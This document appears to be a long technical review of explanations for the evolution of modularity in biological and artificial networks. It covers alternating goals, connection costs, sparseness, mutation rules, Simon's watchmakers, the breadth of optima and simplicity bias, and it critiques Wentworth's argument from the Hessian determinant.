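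Some earlier results count against the diagnosis, at least for circuits. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved logic circuits and models of RNA folding in environments that combined the same subgoals in different ways. The evolved systems adapted quickly even to new combinations. If varying goals had only produced designs tuned to particular switches between goals, the systems should have struggled with these combinations. But adaptability is not the same as modularity, and the result doesn't explain what happened in the retina networks.

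The team also considered a simpler explanation, that their algorithm couldn't find the modular solutions. Such solutions exist, since Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved modular networks on the same retina task by penalizing connections (*The evolutionary origins of modularity*, 2013).

No later replication seems to have settled the matter. The nearest independent evidence is also negative. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts and parasites in which the target pattern of gene activity alternated. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, or in a variant where only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. The task and type of network were different from Kashtan and Alon's, so this isn't a replication.

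### Two patterns at once

Modules may evolve even if goals don't alternate. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated gene regulatory networks, sets of genes that switch each other on and off. The same genes often have to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body. The simulations showed that selection for an additional pattern can make a network more modular.

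In the model, each gene can activate another gene (+1), repress it (−1) or leave it alone (0). At each step, a gene is on if its inputs add up to more than zero, and off otherwise. The network has to maintain a target pattern of gene activity. To test this, the simulation flips each gene in the pattern with a probability of 15%, runs the network, and scores how close it comes to the original pattern. After a period with one target, the network has to maintain a second one as well. The main example has ten genes. The first five have the same activity in both targets, and the other five have opposite activity.

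Connections between these two groups are a problem. Suppose a gene in the second group activates a gene in the first group. The activating gene's activity is reversed between the two targets, but the other gene's activity should stay the same, so the connection pushes that gene the right way in one target and the wrong way in the other. The same is true of any connection between the groups, in either direction, whether it activates or represses. Connections within a group don't have this problem. With only one target, connections between the groups can be as useful as any others.

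The network's fitness is its average score over the two targets. This resembles the linear model with fast switching, where A climbs the average of two fitness functions. In both cases, one structure has to serve several goals, whether or not they alternate, and connections between the modules help with some goals and hurt with others.

However, the effect is weak. In experiments by Qin and colleagues with two targets, networks that reproduced without crossover, which combines parts of two parents, ended with an average Q-score of 0.20 out of a possible 0.5. The average was 0.34 with a form of crossover designed to keep the modules intact. Qin and colleagues contrast this with living things, in which modular designs generally dominate a population.

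They also concluded that less modular networks maintained the targets more reliably, but their comparison can't support this. From each run, they compared the fittest of the most modular networks with the least modular of the fittest networks. The second network has the highest fitness in the run, so the first can't beat it. The maximum possible fitness is 1 − e⁻³, or about 0.9502. The networks from the fittest group averaged 0.9502, and those from the most modular group averaged 0.9482. The comparison does show that non-modular networks can get top scores, since the fittest group had an average Q of only 0.17.

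Qin and colleagues took 40 of these fit but less modular networks and deleted every connection between the two groups. The deletions made 24 of them fitter, in one case raising fitness from 0.9472 to 0.9502. Better, fully modular networks were only a few deletions away, and the mutation rule favoured deletions, yet evolution hadn't produced them. The researchers suspect that random differences in the fitness test from one generation to the next hid the improvement.

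Another reason may be that the improvement is too small for selection to establish modules, even if selection favours them. When parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, a network that scores 0.9502 leaves only about 0.3% more offspring than one that scores 0.9472. In a population of 100, as in these runs, chance will usually outweigh such a small advantage.

Modularity also increases more when networks have fewer connections, according to *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's mutation rule keeps networks sparse, because a gene with more than two regulators is more likely to lose a connection than to gain one. With ten genes, this pulls the network towards about 20 of 100 possible connections. Some of the modularity may therefore depend on this bias towards sparseness.

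### Is modularity what helps?

Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that the evolutionary advantages people attribute to modularity come from an alignment between the ways an organism can vary and the directions of selection, not from modularity itself. Modularity can make this alignment easier to achieve, but it isn't sufficient.

Suppose separate genes control the length and depth of a bird's beak. If the available food changes so that longer beaks are better, a mutation can lengthen the beak without making it deeper. But if the birds need beaks that are both longer and deeper, a gene that enlarges the whole beak would be more useful, because one mutation could change both dimensions. The modularity of separate genes therefore helps only when selection favors changing one dimension without the other.

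Lorenz and colleagues describe a mathematical study by Welch and Waxman that found the same pattern. In the model, each mutation could affect only the traits in one module. Restricting mutations this way, rather than letting them affect every trait, sped up adaptation when a single trait was badly adapted but could slow it when all the traits were equally badly adapted.

Altenberg's objection seems right, and it applies directly to modularly varying goals. Kashtan and Alon chose goals that changed in ways modules could easily accommodate. The pattern-counting network is aligned with the switch from AND to OR without having a module for each side. A changing environment therefore selects for the ability to make the particular changes it repeatedly requires.

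A defender of the argument can reply that real environments require too many different adjustments for any set of shortcuts to cover. If temperature, food and predators vary independently, a design that can adjust its response to each one separately will suit most of the conditions it meets. This is plausible, but it depends on the environment, and the benefit disappears if these things usually change together.

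### What the environment must provide

The argument works only if successive goals share subproblems and most changes affect only one subproblem or the way the subproblems combine. The changes must come often enough to keep modularity from decaying, but leave enough time to adapt. They must also be varied enough that selection doesn't favor designs tuned to a few particular switches between goals. Qin and colleagues note that natural environments fluctuate constantly, but that it's unclear how modular the fluctuations are.

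Some evidence comes from living things. Kashtan and colleagues cite research in which bacteria from relatively constant environments, such as parasites that live inside cells, seemed to have less modular metabolic networks than bacteria from varied environments such as soil. They also cite a finding that proteins whose function has changed little, such as those in ribosomes, are typically less modular than proteins that have repeatedly duplicated and specialised. Both findings fit the theory, but they are correlations. Bacteria that live inside cells also tend to lose genes that their hosts make unnecessary, and this loss could itself change the structure of their networks.

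The AI Safety Camp team proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis as a more general reason to expect modular change. According to the hypothesis, a small amount of information about one part of the world is enough to predict most of its effects on the rest. For example, the air around an animal contains an enormous number of molecules, but for most purposes the animal only needs to respond to a few summaries, such as temperature. The hypothesis also includes the claim that many different kinds of mind, including human minds, will use the same summaries.

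In this argument, these summaries are the interfaces between parts of the environment. The molecules in the air can behave in countless ways, but they affect an animal's body heat mainly through the temperature. If the climate gets colder, the animal needs a different way to keep warm, but it may not need a different way to walk. One part of its problem has changed, and a separate system for regulating temperature could adapt to that change.

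This supports only part of the argument. Narrow interfaces allow parts of the environment to change independently, but don't guarantee that they will. An ice age changes the temperature, the terrain and the food supply together, even if each can be summarized simply. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that changes happen at a suitable rate.

The claim about minds has a different weakness, because it already assumes a lot about what selection produces. Even if it is true, it is about the information a system uses, not the system's architecture.

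## Does charging for connections select for modules?

A rival explanation is that modularity evolves because connections take resources to build and run. Selection removes the connections that contribute too little, and the network that remains tends to be modular, even if the environment doesn't change. On this account, adaptability is a by-product of modularity, not the reason it evolved. Clune and colleagues trace the idea to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, in 1899.

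This explanation avoids a weakness of the argument from changing goals, which is that a modular design's ability to adapt quickly helps only when the goal next changes. A network with fewer connections saves resources in every generation.

### The retina task with a cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 on the retina task, with "left and right" as the goal. Each half of the retina has 16 possible patterns. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) describes a version in which 8 of the 16 are targets, so the correct answer is "yes" for 64 of the 256 possible images.

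The goal stayed the same throughout. In one treatment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favored networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. To calculate the lengths, Clune and colleagues fixed the positions of the inputs and the output and put every other neuron where it made this sum smallest. They made performance matter more than connection length by taking length into account only 25% of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs, each with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

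They also tested how the networks adapted to a new goal. They ran extra trials until each treatment had 50 networks with perfect scores, then switched the goal from "left and right" to "left or right". They repeated the experiment in the opposite direction.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q-score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
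| Runs with a neuron that solves each side | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs that reached a perfect score, "and" goal | about 16% | about 45% |
| Runs that reached a perfect score, "or" goal | about 14% | about 43% |
| Median generations to adapt, "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt, "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Networks did better at the task when selection also penalized connections. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because these networks had fewer neurons and connections, so there were fewer parameters to optimize.

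A search for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including many that had high connection costs and were not modular. Selection for performance alone can therefore produce modules on this task, but there is little reason to expect it to. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Selecting for low connection cost favours these networks but doesn't always find them, since 44% of the runs with a cost did not separate the two sides.

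The faster adaptation fits the claim that modules make a network easier to change, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of modules. The connection cost stayed in place after the goal switched, so the two groups differed in selection pressure as well as starting structure.

Modularity rose further when Clune and colleagues combined the connection cost with alternating goals. With a fixed goal, the connection cost alone produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at their most effective, and more than they did when the goals switched infrequently. These results are also independent evidence that alternating goals can produce modules on the retina task, an effect that the AI Safety Camp team failed to find. Clune and colleagues suggest that a connection cost could create some modularity at first, and selection for adaptability could then increase it. Selection for adaptability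 might not be able to start the process by itself, because a network needs some modularity before it adapts any faster.

The result also holds outside the retina task. On two tasks built from XOR problems, networks evolved separate modules in nearly every run with a penalty on connections and almost never without one. Clune and colleagues report that another group found the same effect in computer chip design. A second objective alone doesn't explain the effect, because rewarding networks for a high random number did not make them more modular.

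### Fewer connections or shorter ones

A penalty on connections can depend on their number or their length. If it depends only on number, a connection between distant parts adds the same penalty as one between neighbours. If it depends on squared length, a connection ten units long adds as much as a hundred connections one unit long. Selection under a length penalty therefore favours removing connections between distant parts first, and keeping neurons that interact a lot close together.

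In living things, the length of connections may matter more than their number. Many biological signals seem to take few resources. A signalling molecule that drifts through a bacterium needs no wire, and adding another target may not take many more. But interactions between cells are mostly local, since cells push on their neighbours and release chemicals that act nearby. If a task requires a group of cells to interact constantly, the group can't spread over the whole body, so it may have to specialise and rely on other groups for everything else. A body could therefore be modular without being sparse, with many connections within each tissue and few long-distance links between tissues.

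In the retina experiments, penalizing the number of connections gave similar results to penalizing their length, so the experiments don't show that distance matters more. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the inputs, so that pixels from the same side were no longer grouped together, the median Q-score was 0.35, not significantly different from the score with the original positions. On a task this small, selection for fewer connections was apparently enough to produce modularity. The case for distance rests on how common local interaction is in nature.

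Local connections can also produce a high Q-score in a network with no distinct parts. One example is a ring of 100 nodes, each connected to the two nearest nodes on each side. Cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes gives a Q-score of 0.75, because 85% of the connections stay inside an arc, compared with the 10% expected by chance. But every node is connected in the same way, so the arcs could start at any node and the score would be the same. A penalty on distance may therefore explain why connected nodes are close together, but not why a network has boundaries between groups of nodes.

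### Sparse is not the same as modular

Sparse networks can get high Q-scores even if their connections are random. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, Carlos Espinosa-Soto found an average Q-score of 0.28 for random ten-node networks with 20 connections and 0.14 for those with 50. The difference disappeared when he compared each network with random networks with the same number of connections.

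This matters for the retina results because Clune and colleagues measured modularity by the Q-score of the best division, and the networks that evolved under a connection cost had fewer connections. Some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 is probably due to sparseness. The cost also raised the Q-score on a task with no separate parts, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on, though the score was lower than on the normal retina task. The neurons' behavior is better evidence of modularity. In 39% of runs with a cost, one neuron gave the correct answer for the left side and another gave it for the right. This never happened without a cost, and sparseness alone would be unlikely to produce it.

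Espinosa-Soto also simulated gene networks that had to maintain a second pattern of activity as well as their original one. He measured their modularity in standard deviations above the average for random networks with the same number of connections. In networks with about 30 of 100 possible connections, the score rose from about −0.1 to 2.6 after selection for the second pattern. In networks with about 70 connections, it rose from about 0.1 to 1.3. So the dense networks also became more modular, without losing connections.

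Penalizing connections makes every connection slightly harmful. Selection for a second pattern, however, acts only against connections between certain groups of genes, and it can replace them with connections inside the groups without reducing the total number of connections.

Espinosa-Soto also examined 12 published gene networks that control development in plants and animals. All 12 were more modular than the average random network with the same number of connections, although one was only 0.4 standard deviations above it. Something other than sparseness must have contributed to their modularity.

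### Sparseness without a cost

Mutations can also make networks sparse, even if connections don't reduce fitness. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander et al., 2013) illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, whose sum should be 1. All pairs with this sum are equally fit. The populations spread out along the line of solutions when mutations added random amounts to x or y, but gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1) when mutations multiplied x or y by a random number.

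Multiplication keeps weak connections weak, since multiplying 0.5 by 1.2 adds 0.1 but multiplying 0.01 by 1.2 adds only 0.002. In most of the simulations, mutations were also more likely to shrink a connection than to enlarge it. For example, the multipliers 0.5 and 1.5 were equally likely, but undoing a halving takes a doubling, which was less likely. Friedlander and colleagues found that networks still became sparse without this asymmetry, when doubling was as likely as halving.

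In their main model, signals pass through two matrices, A and B, whose product should equal a goal matrix. When the goal is the identity matrix, each signal should affect only its own output. Any invertible matrix paired with its inverse is a perfect solution, and almost all of these pairs mix the signals between A and B. Multiplicative mutations nevertheless made both matrices diagonal, with each signal on its own path, while additive mutations left the signals mixed.

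When every signal had to affect every output, multiplicative mutations still made the matrices sparse, but not modular. In some runs both matrices were triangular, with zeros only on one side of the diagonal. So in this model, sparseness leads to separate modules only if the goal has separate parts.

Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplication is the more realistic rule for biology. Mutations change the binding energy between molecules by amounts that roughly add up, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy. However, modules didn't evolve if selection was too strict, because the populations couldn't escape from non-modular solutions.

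Clune and colleagues also tried making mutations up to ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, instead of imposing a cost, but the networks did not end up with fewer connections or become modular. One possible reason is that a single mutation could restore a removed connection at full strength, whereas a weak connection in Friedlander and colleagues' model could recover only gradually. If so, evolving modularity without a connection cost requires connections to be slow to return as well as easy to lose.

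It's unclear whether anything similar happens in gradient descent, where the amount added to each weight doesn't necessarily shrink as the weight approaches zero.

### Training networks under a cost

According to Clune and colleagues, a 1992 study found that a preference for short connections made a learning network more modular, but a later study failed to reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

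More recent work gives recurrent networks, whose neurons can feed signals back to each other, a layout in physical space. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, cite earlier research in which a cost on long connections gave such networks some of the structure and activity patterns of the cortex. In their own experiment, each network had 100 neurons representing 100 regions of the human brain and had to remember a stimulus and recognise it later. They compared three kinds of network:

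- Unconstrained networks reached 92% accuracy after training, where chance was 33%, and took about 4,000 passes through training to level off.
- Networks in which information could enter only through visual regions and leave only through association regions reached 74%, and took about 21,000 passes.
- Networks with the same restriction and a penalty based on the distances between brain regions reached 76%, and took about 12,000 passes.

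The distance penalty therefore nearly halved the training time of the restricted networks without reducing their accuracy. Only the networks with the penalty had activity that predicted human brain activity better than chance. Their connections came to resemble the brain's layout early in training, but the resemblance partly declined as the networks mastered the task, which suggests that the task needed some connections that the penalty discouraged. A network can resemble a brain without dividing its task into parts, so these results are better evidence about the effects of distance than about modules.

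Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when saving energy makes individual neurons specialise. In their model, a network must encode several variables in the activity of its neurons and then recover them perfectly. A neuron's activity can't be negative, and the network minimises

average squared activity + λ × (sum of squared weights).

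Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1, average zero and are uncorrelated. A neuron that encodes one of them needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. With two such neurons, the energy due to the biases is 1² + 1² = 2. Now suppose a single neuron encodes the sum of the variables. If both can be −1 at once, it needs a bias of 2, and the energy due to the bias is 2² = 4, which is more than with separate neurons. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough, and the energy is 1.2² = 1.44, which is less than with separate neurons.

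In the full model, specialisation depends mainly on whether extreme values of the variables occur together. If every combination of extremes occurs in the data, each neuron in the lowest-energy network encodes at most one variable. In one example, removing a single data point changed the best solution to one where some neurons encode more than one variable. So neurons may specialise in one environment but not in another, even with the same energy budget.

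The condition for specialisation also doesn't depend on λ, which sets the penalty on connection weights. In this model, the energy penalty on neural activity separates the variables, not the penalty on the weights.

Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Different neurons encoded the two kinds of information when activity could not be negative and both activity and weights were penalized, but not without these constraints. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the data caused the neurons to mix the two again.

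Even when wiring forms separate groups, each group may not take on its own job. Béna and Goodman's earlier experiments with pairs of digits showed this for networks with few connections between two halves. Their later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), also varied the number of neurons in each half and how strongly the two digits were correlated. Strong correlation prevented specialisation because each digit gave a lot of information about the other.

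The number of connections between the halves had the greatest effect when each half received only its own digit, but the number of neurons mattered most when both halves received both digits. The halves began to specialise once they had too few neurons for either one to recognise both digits alone. A shortage of neurons can therefore encourage specialisation where a shortage of connections would not.

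Other experiments needed a more direct pressure for specialisation. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels. Their neurons mixed the channels unless training also penalised the information shared between two groups of neurons.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* reports that a network loses accuracy when penalties concentrate its weights inside predefined groups, and that the groups don't gain meaningful roles. The paper's alternative method produces specialised groups by making them compete for inputs, with no penalty on connections. Only the group with the strongest response stays active for each image, and training encourages the network to use all the groups about equally over many images. On a task with 100 kinds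 of image, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as chance would predict.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the pressure, and in some they also set the boundaries between groups. The results show what a penalty on connections can do, but not that ordinary selection imposes one.

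### Where the cost is real

According to Clune and colleagues, the strongest evidence that selection minimises connection costs comes from blood vessels and nervous systems. Several studies suggest that evolution has kept the total length of the brain's wiring close to the minimum. But brains also have expensive long-range connections and densely connected hubs, as Béna and Goodman point out, so this minimisation has limits.

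The case is weaker for networks of genes and proteins. Clune and colleagues suggest that a gene may run out of nearby places for regulating proteins to attach, and that a protein has limited surface for binding others. They describe these as hypotheses that need more work. If such networks turn out to be modular even where extra connections barely reduce fitness, selection against connections can't be the general explanation for modularity.

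Gradient descent doesn't penalize connections unless someone adds a penalty to the training objective. An unnecessary connection takes up memory and computing time, but the network's error doesn't include either. Weight decay, the closest technique in common use, penalizes the strength of connections rather than their number or length. It shrinks weights during training, and in its simplest form amounts to a penalty on the sum of their squares.

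A penalty per connection and a penalty on squared weights can have opposite effects. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and a neuron needs a total weight of 1 from them. The penalty per connection is lower if the neuron uses only one input, but the penalty on squared weights is lower if it splits the weight between both, as in the linear model by Kashtan and colleagues.

Weight decay can favour fewer paths through a deep network, even though it favours spreading weight across a single layer. If the overall strength of a chain of connections is the product of its weights, then with two connections per chain, one chain of strength 1 has the same minimum penalty as two separate chains of strength ½, which is 2. With three connections per chain, the minimum penalty is 3 for the single chain and about 3.8 for the pair.

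Weight decay is still quite different from the connection penalty in the retina experiments, because it ignores distance. The neurons in an ordinary artificial network have no positions. Weight decay may make some networks sparser, but they would become modular only if the task also rewarded keeping its parts separate.

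## Are modular designs easier for a selection process to find?

Modules could be common even if they neither speed up adaptation nor save resources. Selection can only keep designs that arise, so if a process reaches modular designs more easily than non-modular ones, most of the designs it keeps may be modular. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this idea with a parable about two watchmakers.

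### The watchmakers

Tempus and Hora both make watches with 1,000 parts, and both are often interrupted by the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger sub-assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part, Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but about nine in ten of his attempts at an assembly succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

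The ratio is actually closer to 2,000. Adding k parts in a row without an interruption takes an average of (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1)/0.01 additions, which comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and 1,174 for Hora's. Simon's shortcut counts only about five parts for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss from an interruption, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

Simon warned against taking the number seriously, but he concluded that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are and how they are spread out. On this view, hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that "have the time to evolve".

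The parable assumes that stable sub-assemblies exist and doesn't explain where they come from. In evolution, a stable intermediate must survive and reproduce, but a partly built watch doesn't work. The time saved also comes from the stability of the sub-assemblies rather than from the grouping. If every partial watch held together, Tempus could add his parts one by one and finish after about 1,010 additions, slightly ahead of Hora. Simon's definition of hierarchy allows for this, because he counts a simple chain such as nylon as a hierarchy with a span of one. But such a chain has no groups of parts that interact more with each other than with the rest.

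Building something in stages doesn't guarantee that its parts will interact weakly. Simon treats weak interaction as a separate property, which he calls near decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the overall state of the others. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, where each room soon reaches an even temperature but the whole building takes days to do so. He claims this property for only some kinds of hierarchy.

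His other example, a safe, is closer to modularity. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. He needs far fewer because the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others and the clicks let him find each one separately. A modular design is like the faulty safe if improving one part helps whatever state the other parts are in. But it may also be possible to improve a tangled design a little at a time, so a tangled design isn't necessarily like the working safe.

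### Are modular optima broader?

Wentworth gives a different reason to expect selection to find modular designs. They may be broad optima, meaning they stay good under most small changes to their parameters. He offers several arguments for this, which he calls "hand-wavy".

One argument is based on the small interface between a module and the rest of the system. If a module has 50 parameters but affects the rest of the system only through three numbers, there should be many ways to change the parameters without changing those numbers, and so without affecting the rest of the system.

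This works if the three numbers are fixed quantities, such as an animal's resting temperature, but most modules have to respond to inputs. The tax module in the billing network outputs a single number, which has to be right for every bill. A thousand different bills impose a thousand conditions on the 50 parameters, so counting no longer guarantees any freedom to change them. Wentworth's argument also doesn't compare modular networks with tangled ones. A tangled network with 1,000 parameters and three outputs also has more parameters than conditions, and changes in different parts of it can cancel out. The argument therefore gives a reason why a modular optimum might be broad, but not why it should be broader than other optima.

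Another argument, which Wentworth calls "more questionable", is that if each parameter affects only one module, most mutations will damage only one module. The rest will still work, so performance won't fall much as long as the system can cope with losing a module. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which some systems don't meet. For example, a car with failed brakes is dangerous even if the engine is fine.

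He supports this argument with a calculation about curvature, the rate at which the slope changes near an optimum. For two parameters, the curvatures form a matrix (the Hessian) with the determinant

(curvature along x) × (curvature along y) − (interaction)².

The interaction term measures how much the effect of changing one parameter depends on the other. Wentworth measures the width of the peak by the determinant. He observes that the determinant is largest when the interaction is zero, and concludes that peaks are broadest when interactions are small. He says this extends to more parameters and to interactions between modules.

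He is right about the determinant but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because a larger determinant means a narrower peak. Consider the loss

L = x² + y² + bxy,

which has a curvature of 2 along each axis and an interaction of b, where b is between −2 and 2. The region where the loss is at most e is an ellipse with area

2πe / √(4 − b²).

The expression under the root is the determinant. The area is 3.14e when b is 0, 3.63e when b is 1, and about 10e when b is 1.9. Measured by area, interaction makes the optimum broader, because changes to the two parameters can partly cancel. When b is 1, raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.01, compared with 0.02 without interaction. Raising both by 0.1 increases it by 0.03, so the region is narrower in that direction. Overall, the region gains more area than it loses.

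The same is true for any number of parameters. According to Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of such a matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, which here are the curvatures along the axes. A nonzero determinant equals this product only when there are no interactions. The volume of the low-loss region is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so among optima with the same curvature along every axis, the one without interactions has the smallest volume. Fischer's inequality, a version for blocks, implies that if everything inside the modules stays the same, the volume is smallest when the modules don't interact. None of the six comments under Wentworth's essay on the Alignment Forum disputes his step from the determinant to breadth.

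### Which kind of breadth matters?

The argument can still hold if breadth is measured by something other than volume. In the example, the largest curvature in any direction rises from 2 to 3 as b goes from 0 to 1. In general, interactions can't bring this maximum below the largest curvature along an axis. An optimum without interactions is therefore the broadest when breadth is measured in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

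This kind of breadth matters for gradient descent because steps that are too long for the curvature overshoot the minimum. Near a minimum like this one, gradient descent with step size s moves away if the steepest curvature is greater than 2/s. With a step size of 0.8, the limit is 2.5, so gradient descent would settle at the optimum with b = 0 but not at the one with b = 1. With a step size of 0.5, the limit is 4, and it would settle at either. Gradient descent can therefore favour weak interactions, but in this example it does so only when the limit falls between the two curvatures.

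For random mutations, the interaction may not matter. A mutation that changes only x by d adds d² to the loss, whatever b is. If mutations change both parameters independently and are equally likely to raise or lower each, the interaction term averages to zero.

These comparisons all hold the curvature along each axis fixed, but real modular and tangled designs would probably differ in curvature too. The correction therefore removes one reason to think that modular optima take up more volume, but it isn't evidence that they are narrow. Volume is the measure that matters if selection finds designs by something like random sampling.

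In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Charlie Steiner doubted that evolution selects for breadth. The modularity of animal body plans seems to let small mutations have large effects that aren't automatically bad, such as adding a whole body segment. He suggested that evolution favours modules with simple interfaces because they can be copied and pasted with a good chance of success, not because they hide the effects of mutations. To him, the important property is how little the genome has to change when the environment does, whereas breadth is about how little fitness falls when the genome changes.

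Steiner admitted that he didn't know much about the period when body plans evolved, but one of Wentworth's examples of modularity supports him. Manipulating specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs, which doesn't leave the fly's overall function intact. The two ideas are compatible, since a genome could have many mutations that do nothing and a few with large, usable effects. But only the harmless mutations make an optimum broad. If the mutations with large effects explain why body plans are modular, the explanation is closer to Altenberg's, in which evolution benefits when the available variation matches the changes that selection requires.

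### Simple designs take up more room

Volume can also affect which designs arise. If a million genomes encode one design and ten encode another, random mutation will produce the first far more often, even if both are equally fit.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle et al., 2022) argues that the designs many different genomes can produce tend to be simple. The paper compares mutation to monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing any particular string of 1,000 digits, such as "01" repeated 500 times. But if a computer runs what the monkey types, a 21-character program can print that string, and the monkey has a 1 in M²¹ chance of typing the program. A genome is more like the program than the output, because development turns it into an organism. If a design needs only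 a short set of instructions, much of the genome can vary without changing the result.

More precisely, for many such systems the probability P that a random genome produces design p has an upper limit,

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b),

where K(p) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants for the system. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit.

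Johnston and colleagues tested this with simulated evolution of shapes made of square tiles that stick together. All 13,079,255 shapes made of exactly 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness. Only 17 of them belong to the two most symmetric classes, but these 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. Selection can't favor one equally fit shape over another, so the preference for symmetric shapes must have come from which shapes mutation tended to produce.

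Real molecules provide similar evidence. Symmetric structures are far more common among known protein complexes than among all possible ones. For short RNA molecules, Johnston and colleagues found that how often random sequences fold into each structure predicts fairly well how often that structure appears in a database of natural RNA. The correlation was 0.71 for molecules 30 nucleotides long, and 0.92 for a coarser classification of molecules 100 nucleotides long. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 biochemical parameters, the natural pattern of activity was the simplest they found and the most likely to come from random parameters.

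Selection could also produce some of this simplicity. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that the best solution to a problem is often simple because the physical constraints that define the problem are simple. There is also less evidence about whole organisms than about molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a bias towards simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are computer-generated figures that loosely imitate development. But it says that clear evidence from real development will probably be harder to get. Johnston and colleagues add that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect.

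### Is a simple design a modular one?

The symmetric shapes are simple because they repeat the same few pieces. Modules that do different jobs each need their own description, so a bias towards simplicity doesn't necessarily favour them. In the linear model by Kashtan and colleagues, for example, the mixed matrix that is fittest for a single goal has ½ in all four entries, so it is at least as easy to describe as the modular one.

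Johnston and colleagues suggest a less direct way that simplicity could lead to modularity. Simple components tend to tolerate mutations, so they can acquire an extra function, such as binding to another protein, without losing their original one. This could make it easier for evolution to combine existing components into modular wholes. The simulations of tile shapes do not test this possibility.

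*Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil, 2018) reports simulations in which mutations favoured simple results. With this bias, evolution tended to reach its target faster, and it could produce modularity by preserving structures that had already appeared. But the researchers built the bias into the mutations, so the simulations are better evidence that a bias towards simplicity can lead to modularity than that natural mutations have such a bias.

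Czégel (2025), in *Goal Assembly as a Formalism of Evolvable Design*, proposes a reason why hierarchical systems would have this bias. When a part near the top of a hierarchy doesn't depend on one of its components, nothing below that component matters either. In a binary tree with 16 four-state variables at the bottom, if the top doesn't depend on one of its two branches, eight variables can take any value, so at least 4⁸ = 65,536 settings give the same result. If only a single bottom variable had no effect, that minimum would be four. This may explain why some results have far more settings than others. But the extra settings come from a branch that has no effect, so the mechanism doesn't favour a design in which both branches do useful work.

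### Volume in neural networks

Neural networks seem to have a similar bias. Johnston and colleagues cite work showing that networks with random parameters mostly computed simple functions, and that training by a form of gradient descent found each function about as often as random sampling did. The volume of parameter space that produces a function may therefore help predict how often gradient descent finds it, even though gradient descent doesn't choose parameters at random.

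Wentworth uses the volume argument to argue for search in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). In the discussion under the post, Ivan Vendrov questioned the volume argument. He reasoned that if trained networks had so many unnecessary parameters, it should be possible to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. His rough impression was that performance dropped dramatically when models were compressed by more than about a factor of two. He also thought the usual explanation for why large networks generalise was that weight decay favours small weights, not short descriptions.

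Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is already a lot, because the volume around an optimum is enormous if half the directions are completely flat. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, and keeping the loss low confines each of them to a hundredth of its range. Freeing 50 of them multiplies the volume by 100⁵⁰. He also pointed out that free directions may not line up with individual parameters. If the product of two weights has to be 1, one can grow as the other shrinks, which gives a free direction, but neither can be zero. A network can therefore have many free directions without many parameters that an engineer could delete.

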